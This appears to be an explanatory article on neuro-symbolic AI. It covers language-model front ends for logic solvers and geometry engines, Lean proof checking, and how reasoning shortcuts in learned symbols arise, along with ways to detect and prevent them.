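Many systems now use a language model to translate ordinary text into facts and rules, and a logic engine to derive the answer. The engine's inferences are valid, but the model can write its predicted answer into the premises, and the engine will derive it. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the model may add. The model proposes facts and rules, and a source checker tests each one against the text. A solver derives an answer from the accepted ones, and a second checker reviews the derivation before the system releases the answer. If two readings of the same text lead to different answers, the system gives none.

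Li and colleagues prove that, if both checkers are sound, every answer the system gives follows deductively from the accepted facts and rules. The system records the support for each accepted premise, and removing a source also removes every stored conclusion that depended on it.

A second result holds even if the model misreads its input. If source facts cannot use any relation that appears in a rule's conclusion, the model cannot insert a derived conclusion as a premise. In the family example, it could write Parent facts but not "Alice is a grandparent of Charlie". It could still cause that conclusion to be derived by listing the wrong children for Alice.

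The first assumption, that the source checker is sound, is the weak point. Li and colleagues say they have not established this for the checkers of ordinary text used in their experiments. In one experiment, the checker is a language model that rereads the passage, and it can repeat a mistake from the first reading.

On 240 legal questions that each required chaining two to four rules, a language model answered 84.6% correctly alone and 98.8% with a solver. The complete system, which adds checks and can refuse to answer, scored 97.1% with refusals counted as errors. It answered 233 questions, all correctly, which by the 3/n rule puts its error rate on such questions below about 1.3%. So the solver accounts for the gain in accuracy, and the checks mostly determine which questions go unanswered.

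With harder texts, wrong answers get through. The table shows the results for two language models, Seed and DeepSeek, on a benchmark about contracts and another about medical calculations:

| Benchmark and model | Questions answered | Wrong among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 93.0% | 12.4% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 11.3% |
| Medical, Seed | 78.0% | 7.1% |
| Medical, DeepSeek | 66.6% | 4.8% |

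A deterministic program computed these answers from its inputs, so most of the errors presumably lie in what the model took from the text. To measure what source checking adds, Li and colleagues kept the models' readings of the contracts fixed. After two readings had agreed, 252 of DeepSeek's answers were still wrong. Checking the sources again removed 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. For Seed, it removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. Reading a text twice helps only if the two readings contain different errors. Of the five language models tested on the legal questions, the two that tended to repeat their own mistakes did 7.9 percentage points worse in the full system than with their best alternative method.

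Geometry has fixed theorems, which makes the steps easier to check. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes OMNI-GEO, a solver for plane, solid and analytic geometry. A language model translates the text and diagram into formal conditions. During the search, it also suggests theorems to apply, points to add and equations to try. An engine applies the theorems, does the algebra and records what each result depends on. If the model adds an unproved statement, such as that M is the midpoint of AB, the engine can use it but marks it as open until the given conditions or a later derivation confirm it.

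The soundness theorem assumes that every theorem in the engine's library is correct and correctly applied, and that the algebra outputs only values its equations imply, rather than, for example, picking one of two possible roots. Under these assumptions, if the record of a derivation is complete, the answer follows from the formal conditions and any open statements. A poor language model can make the search fail, but it cannot make such a derivation invalid. Xu and colleagues add that this soundness is relative to the translated problem and does not guarantee that the translation matches the original text and diagram.

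With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, OMNI-GEO solved 94.2%, 88.5% and 89.8% of the problems in three benchmarks. The model alone solved 71.6%, 78.2% and 61.7%. OMNI-GEO's scores count every problem on which the engine reaches the goal and the answer matches the reference, so they measure correct answers, not complete proofs. When the system translated each problem in one pass, without checks and repairs, its average score fell by 9.6 points.

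Proof checkers take this division of labour furthest. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step against fixed rules. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe that Lean guarantees that the proofs of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, are correct, while the network's reasons for proposing a step remain opaque.

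The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been an open conjecture since the late 1970s. It implies that nobody can compute the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions in Lean. Lean's proof checker would reject a flawed step, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote the proofs or understand how they found the argument. Readers still have to check that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP are the ones mathematicians mean, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

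### When the symbols do not mean what the rules assume

A wrong definition in Lean would leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Learned symbols have a similar problem, which is harder to spot because nobody wrote their definitions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network detects the two conditions in camera images, but the training data show only whether the car should stop. If the network learns to report "red light" whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian, the car still stops exactly when it should, so training does not correct the error.

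The mistake appears when the rules change, for example to let the car pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. Given an image of a person crossing the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the car drives on, even though every inference is valid. An engineer could have proved beforehand that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have shown that "pedestrian" is true whenever a person is in the road.

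Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises because training rewards a network for the total probability it gives to readings that lead to the right answer, however it divides that probability among them. Suppose a system learns to read digits from the sums of pairs of images, and the only training pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right (6, 10, 10 and 12) but every digit wrong. When it is shown a 0 and a 2, it answers 4 instead of 2.

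Evans and Grefenstette had already seen such a shortcut in 2017, when they let their system learn what each image stands for. When trained on the relation "is one less than", it mapped the image of each digit n to 9 − n and then used the relation "is one more than", which it already had. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic analysis of these shortcuts. It shows that they are unintended optimal solutions of the training problem, so training for longer does not remove them.

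*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) shows that the problem affects DeepProbLog, systems that relax their rules into fuzzy logic, and networks that learn rules through penalties. Relaxing the rules usually preserves the best solutions, including the shortcuts. In a task that Marra and colleagues describe, a system sees three images and learns only that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* describes a simpler shortcut, in which a system satisfies rules of the form "if P then Q" by never predicting P. The semantic probabilistic layer is less exposed as long as people have labelled everything its rules mention, but this shortcut works wherever labels are missing and the rules provide most of the guidance.

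### Detecting and preventing shortcuts

Accuracy on the final answers cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, but the rules and the training data sometimes can. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, count the ways of assigning meanings to the symbols that satisfy every constraint. If there is only one, the task has no shortcut. For systems that give each symbol a different meaning, they prove that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two meanings in a valid assignment never gives another valid one. The rule "both images show the same digit" fails this test, since a network that reads every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 1 still gets every verdict right.

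Passing the test is not enough. In rock, paper, scissors, swapping any two names breaks the rules. But a system that mistakes rock for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock still gets every winner right, because each beats the next in a circle.

Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and so probably slow in the worst case. When they find alternative assignments, an algorithm adds constraints to eliminate them, taking at most as many rounds as there are alternatives. Finding the smallest set of constraints that eliminates them all is NP-hard. Someone also has to make sure that the added constraints are true.

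In their overview, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four sources: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the range of functions the network can learn, and the training objective. Most remedies, such as training on several tasks at once, address one of these. A car that also has to learn the emergency rule from examples can no longer confuse pedestrians with red lights, because doing so produces wrong answers. Training on several tasks helps only with tasks that somebody thought of in advance.

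The direct remedy is to label the symbols themselves, but labelling them in bulk takes a lot of work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Soft-PNet, that needs only one labelled image per symbol. It represents each symbol by the average embedding of its labelled image and some altered copies. It then compares new images with these averages and trains on the readings that satisfy the rules and look most like the labelled examples. The system thus uses similarity between embeddings for recognition, which it suits, and relies on the rules for the rest. In a task with sums of digits, Soft-PNet read 96% of the digits correctly, against 27% for a method that searched the permitted readings without labelled images. In a task with small sudoku boards, the figures were 99% and 32%. An earlier method that also used one labelled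 image per symbol did about as well, but its designers had to devise a new training objective for each task.

Marra and colleagues list the limits of other approaches. Models trained on both text and images can name concepts without labels, but their errors carry over to the systems that use them. Human ratings of a system's behaviour do not show whether its internal symbols are right, since a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights behaves well until the rules change. People can correct individual symbols as the system runs, but only if they understand what each is supposed to mean.

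When nothing determines what a symbol means, a system can at least detect the ambiguity. One strategy in the overview is to train several networks on the same task. If some detect a pedestrian and others a red light, the disagreement shows that the training data do not distinguish the two, and the car can treat both outputs with caution. If all the networks learn the same shortcut, they agree, and this method misses the ambiguity.

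None of these remedies gives the symbols the kind of guarantee that the rules have. If a network reads 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will still misread at least one digit on about one 4×4 sudoku board in seven, and the exact procedure will then reason correctly from incorrect input.
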